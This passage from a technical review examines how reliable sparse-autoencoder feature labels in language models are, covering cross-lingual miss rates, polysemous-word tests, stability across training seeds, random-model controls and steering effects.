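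The table shows the percentage of misses. The last column is a check that the features are selective, since a feature about airports should be inactive on most unrelated sentences.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script | Unrelated Russian sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 76.8 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 82.1 |
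| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 96.0 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 95.1 |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases and, averaged over the two scripts, 30.1% of Serbian sentences. A reader could not tell this from the labels. In deeper layers, the features became more reliable in English but less reliable in Serbian. The same happened in two smaller Gemma models. In the smallest, the features missed 53.8% of Serbian sentences at the deepest layer tested, compared with 5.9% of English paraphrases.

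The difference between the scripts is the cleanest result, because the two Serbian versions have the same words in the same order. The miss rates are almost equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin rate (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). With labels from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the ratio was 1.36.

The order of the miss rates matches how common each kind of text is online, as expected from the frequency argument for sparse autoencoders. English accounts for 40–45% of the web pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian text online is in Latin script. But Karne didn't vary the training data, so this is only a correlation across four kinds of text.

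The fourfold gap between English and Serbian probably exaggerates the problem. Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, then measured English and Russian misses on rewordings of the same sentences. The features didn't have to be active in Serbian to be chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all features are active on 90% of suitable English and Russian sentences and 60% of Serbian ones, while the other half are active on 60% of English and Russian sentences and 90% of Serbian ones. On average, the features work equally well in all three languages. If the chances are independent, a feature from the first half is active in both English and Russian, and so gets chosen, 81% of the time, compared with 36% for a feature from the other half. The chosen features would then miss 19% of English sentences and 31% of Serbian ones.

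Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The ratio between the scripts doesn't have this problem, because the selection used neither script. Choosing features on Serbian and Russian, then testing them on English, would show how much of the rest is due to selection.

A miss also doesn't mean the model has lost the content. When a specific feature is inactive, a more general one may be active in its place, and Karne didn't look for replacements. The test measures features only at the last token, so a feature that is active on "airport" in the middle of a sentence but not at the full stop counts as a miss.

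Karne inspected 60 of the missed cases by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's top examples. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other 42%, it is unclear why the feature was active on the English and Russian versions.

Two of the published examples show the difference. A feature labelled "airport" is active in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian on a sentence about Timbuktu that ends by mentioning its airport. It is inactive on the Cyrillic version, so it fails to respond to a concept that is plainly in the text. Another feature, labelled "news and politics", is inactive on the Latin-script version of a sentence about suspected bird flu in Croatia and Denmark. That sentence sounds like news but has no politics in it, so the label may be a poor description of what activates the feature. One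 person made all these judgements and could see which script each case came from, so the percentages are approximate.

### A word, a meaning, a topic or the next word

A label that works in every language can still misidentify what a component responds to. A group of tokens around "gift" could come from a component that responds to the letters, the English word, the idea of a present, the whole topic of giving, or contexts in which "gift" is a likely next word. These possibilities are hard to tell apart on ordinary English sentences about gifts, so a useful test needs text on which such components would respond differently.

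| Test word | Letters "gift" | English word "gift" | Meaning "present" | Topic of giving | "Gift" expected next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "present" in "a birthday present" | – | – | Active | Active | – |
| "gift" in "a gift for languages" | Active | Active | – | – | – |
| German *Gift* ("poison") | Active | – | – | – | – |
| Finnish *lahja* ("gift") | – | – | Active | Active | – |
| "party" in "a birthday party" | – | – | – | Active | – |
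| "the" in "She wrapped the" | – | – | – | Active | Active |

These predictions follow from the definitions, not from experiments. Real components will often respond partially, so the activation on each test word needs to be compared with that on ordinary uses of "gift" and on unrelated words of similar frequency.

Synonyms that look different, such as "gift" and "present", separate meaning from spelling within one language. Homographs also separate them, because they have the same spelling but different meanings. False friends are words in different languages that look alike but differ in meaning, such as English "gift" and German *Gift* ("poison").

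The result also depends on the layer. In the first layer, the state at German *Gift* ("poison") contains little beyond the token itself, so a feature there may respond to both the German word and English *gift*. By the middle layers, attention has brought in information from the surrounding German text, so a feature that still responds to both words is more likely to represent the letters.

A held-out language is a fair test only if nobody used it to find or label the component. Serbian meets this condition in Karne's study, but it is closely related to Russian, which Karne did use. Finnish or Japanese would be a harder test of whether a component represents a meaning.

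All these tests measure what activates a component. A component often promotes something different, so researchers need to test what it promotes separately, by changing the component and observing the output.

### What happened with polysemous words

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) runs one of these tests on a large scale with polysemous words, which have several meanings. It uses 1,112 pairs of English sentences from an existing dataset, Word-in-Context. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, with the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. One pair contrasts astronauts walking in outer space with the space between someone's teeth.

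For each pair, the team ran GPT-2 Small on both sentences, found the SAE feature most active at the target word in each, and checked whether the two features were the same. The two main measures are recall, the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features.

Accuracy rose with dictionary size up to about 49,000 features, then levelled off. SAEs with the ordinary ReLU function balanced precision and recall best, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, even though researchers designed JumpReLU and TopK to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. An SAE that scores well on its training objective may therefore not separate meanings well.

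The paper also concludes that deeper layers and attention distinguish meanings better, because specificity was higher there. This evidence is weaker, because specificity can be high even when the features contain no information about meaning. If the top features in some layer differed in 80% of all pairs, whatever the words meant, specificity would be 0.80 but recall only 0.20. The team showed that an SAE with random activations reaches the maximum specificity, and advises against using that measure alone. Yet the comparison of layers relies on it, and the features from attention had a lower overall score than those from other parts of the layer.

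The token lists have a more specific problem. To check that the top features represent word meanings, the team projected some of them onto the vocabulary.

| Word and context | Top seven tokens |
|---|---|
| "ball", a formal dance | "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine", "park", "asso", "asted" |
| "ball", in sport | "handler", "player", "ball", "wright", "hand", "players", "disposal" |
| "space", outer space | "flight", "plane", "shuttle", "gravity", "craft", "Engineers", "planes" |
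| "space", a gap | "Layout", "occupied", "spaces", "vacated", "space", "shuttle", "occupancy" |

Most of the tokens in the first list complete a word when they follow "ball", as in "balloons", "ballistics", "Ballantine" and "ballpark". The paper interprets "park" as a sign of a social gathering, but the feature seems to promote ways of continuing the letters "ball" and has no visible connection with dancing. The pair counts as a success because the top features for the two uses of "ball" differ, but one of those features doesn't represent the meaning the test assigns to it.

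The outer-space list is ambiguous in a similar way. "Flight", "plane", "shuttle" and "craft" relate to space travel, but they are also the words most likely to follow "space", as in "spaceflight" or "space shuttle". "Gravity" and "Engineers" fit the topic better than they fit after "space". "Shuttle" also appears in the list for "space" meaning a gap, where only the phrase "space shuttle" can explain it.

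The team acknowledges that the most active feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning, and suggests comparing the whole pattern of active features instead. The data's distinctions between meanings are also fairly coarse. An open space in the jungle and the space between two teeth count as the same meaning, so an SAE with separate features for clearings and gaps would lose points for making a reasonable distinction. And by default the team trained its SAEs on the Word-in-Context sentences, so SAEs trained on general text may behave differently.

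### Would another training run find the same group?

The preceding tests examine a component that has already been found, but an SAE's training starts from random numbers, and different numbers could lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, with the same settings but different random seeds. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

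Two runs with 32,768 features for one MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, two runs shared 30%. Larger dictionaries lowered the overlap and longer training raised it. SAEs trained with a penalty on activations, like the one at the start of this report, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and SAEs with an activation penalty.

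Paulo and Belrose also had a language model describe the features and measured how well each description predicted where its feature was active. One feature found in both runs responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". Its two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and their descriptions score 0.94 and 0.99. Another feature responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scores 0.865, but its closest partner in the other run has a similarity of only 0.10 and responds to fragments inside longer words. A clear description therefore doesn't show that a second SAE would contain the same feature.

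The paper concludes that an SAE usefully divides up activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly support this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, but give a less pessimistic account of what varies. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and measured how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the other 95. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. This is higher than the figure for Pythia, but the two studies differed in the model, the part of the model, the dictionary size and the definition of a match.

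In this study, the stable features include ones for single words, tight clusters of synonyms and broader concepts with many wordings. The unstable ones respond mostly to punctuation, formatting and fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often.

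Unstable features occupy a lower-dimensional region of activation space than stable features do. This region is much the same from run to run, so the unstable features aren't just noise. Different SAEs seem to divide it along different axes, much as nearly equal singular values allow many choices of singular vectors. A group that fails to reappear may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of axes within a real structure. Comparing the spaces that the features span can reveal this shared structure, which matching features one by one misses.

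GPT-2 was trained mainly on English, so the result covers synonyms better than translations. A group that appears in every run is not an accident of a single run, but it could still come from the text, the model or the method, because all 96 SAEs were trained on the same model and the same text.

### Would an untrained model give the same group?

An untrained model is a better control for the text and the method. Its weights are random, so nothing an SAE finds in it can come from what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, the automatic descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations about equally well. High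 average scores alone therefore can't show that an SAE has recovered something the model learned or uses. The team recommends routine comparisons with random models and measures of how abstract the features are.

This doesn't mean that an untrained model would contain a feature for "bridge" and мост. A random model still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can easily learn a feature for the single token "dog", and "the word dog" is then a perfect description of it. Random vectors for "dog" and "Dog" are nearly at right angles, however, so nothing in the embeddings would lead an SAE to group them. (If the randomisation kept the trained embedding table, form variants would still have similar vectors.)

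Context could still produce some groups. Attention with random weights mixes in earlier tokens without much selection, so the state at a word contains a rough mixture of the words before it. Words used in similar contexts should then get slightly similar states, for the reason Harris gave in 1954. This should produce some topic groups and perhaps some synonym groups, but hardly any groups of translations in different scripts, because French and Russian contexts, for example, share few tokens. If so, an untrained model is an essential control for synonym and topic groups, but matters less for translations across scripts, which it would rarely group.

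Average description scores can't test this, because a feature for one token and a feature for a concept in ten languages can both score perfectly. A direct test would count how many features in the trained and the random model respond to every word in a fixed list of word forms, synonyms or translations. Gerasimov and colleagues have partly addressed this by showing that automatic descriptions reflect stability. Given only a feature's description, GPT-5 could tell whether the feature was stable with 88% accuracy.

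### Steering a shared direction

Researchers often want to change a direction as well as describe it. Adding $\alpha d$ to the model's final state changes the log-ratio of tokens $a$ and $b$ by a fixed amount, ignoring layer normalisation:

$$\Delta\log\frac{p(a\mid c)}{p(b\mid c)}=\alpha\,(u_a-u_b)\cdot d$$

If the direction scores both tokens equally, the right side is zero. Steering makes both more likely, but their relative probability still depends on the context $c$. A direction for "mission" therefore can't promote "mission" over "missions", and it also promotes translations such as the Portuguese *missão*.

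The output may not show that a direction promotes both a word and its translation. Suppose that in an English text "mission" has a probability of 1% and *missão* has a probability of 0.0001%, and that steering multiplies the odds of both by 20. "Mission" rises to about 17%, while *missão* reaches only 0.002%. A researcher who tests the direction on English prompts would see an effect only on the English word, but on Portuguese prompts the same change would mainly affect *missão*. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features taken from an English prompt produced correct French and Chinese answers.

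Steering can also affect words that merely appear in the same list as the intended one. When Arad and colleagues amplified a feature for "mission" in Gemma, the output filled with "statement". Removing a feature can have side effects too. Chanin and colleagues found that the feature for forms of "short" also encodes that the word begins with S, so removing it affected the model's spelling.

The misses Karne reports affect some uses of a feature more than others. Whether a feature is active depends on its encoder vector, so a monitor based on a "violent content" feature may miss violent text in Serbian Cyrillic. Setting the feature to zero would have no effect on that text either, because it is already zero. Adding the feature's decoder vector to the state doesn't require the feature to be active, so it might still change the output. Steering successfully in Serbian therefore wouldn't show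 that the feature can detect anything in Serbian.

### Why a count of features is not a count of concepts

Several singular vectors can correspond to one group of words. Three of Gemma 2 2B's six strongest singular vectors have top tokens that are almost all words with the long s. The fifth and sixth share ten of their top 15 tokens, including the old spellings of "itself", "myself" and "Jesus". Two vectors at right angles can share top tokens because the right angle depends on all 256,000 entries, so disagreement elsewhere can offset agreement on the top few. Counting each vector as a separate concept would give three concepts here, although the tokens suggest one spelling convention.

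With SAEs, the count also depends on the dictionary's size, because features split as it grows and specific features take over from general ones. Training with different seeds produces still more features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of each SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. That is roughly 11,500 features per SAE, or about 103,000 in all, more than three times the size of a single dictionary. Unless this layer represents a very large number of concepts, many of these features must divide the same concepts in different ways.

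Merging similar features helps, but the result depends on the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues treated two features as duplicates if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the earlier example, where each word is a concept direction plus 0.5 times a language direction, the features for "dog" and *chien* have a similarity of 0.8 and would count as one. If the language direction were multiplied by 0.8 instead, their similarity would be 0.61 and they would count as two, even though the words would still share the same concept direction.

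A statement such as "40% of this model's features are multilingual" therefore depends on the dictionary and the matching rule as well as the model. Comparisons between languages or layers are more reliable when all three stay the same, and more reliable still if they hold for several dictionary sizes and seeds.

### Better labels, and how far researchers have tested them

Karne suggests drawing the examples for a label from several languages instead of taking those that activate the feature most. A labelling model given Serbian examples alongside English ones could detect that a feature responds more widely, or more narrowly, than the English ones suggest. This would improve the description but not change the feature, so a monitor would still miss the same Serbian sentences. Karne also suggests flagging features whose activity differs between equivalent texts. The study tests neither proposal.

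A label could also include its range of validity, such as "airports; tested on English, Russian and Serbian; often inactive in Serbian Cyrillic". Karne measured average miss rates across features, but researchers can't yet measure them for individual features. At layer 53, the study has 1,392 feature-sentence pairs for 555 features, an average of about 2.5 sentences per feature. To measure a miss rate of about 10% to within five percentage points, a researcher would need roughly 140 suitable sentences for each feature in each language. A general collection of translated sentences probably doesn't contain that many for features with rare subjects.

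To address the problem of seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs and performed comparably on a standard set of SAE tests. Some features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that the less stable directions also help with reconstruction. So a more reproducible dictionary need not be worse, at least for GPT-2. The researchers didn't test whether its features cover translations more completely.
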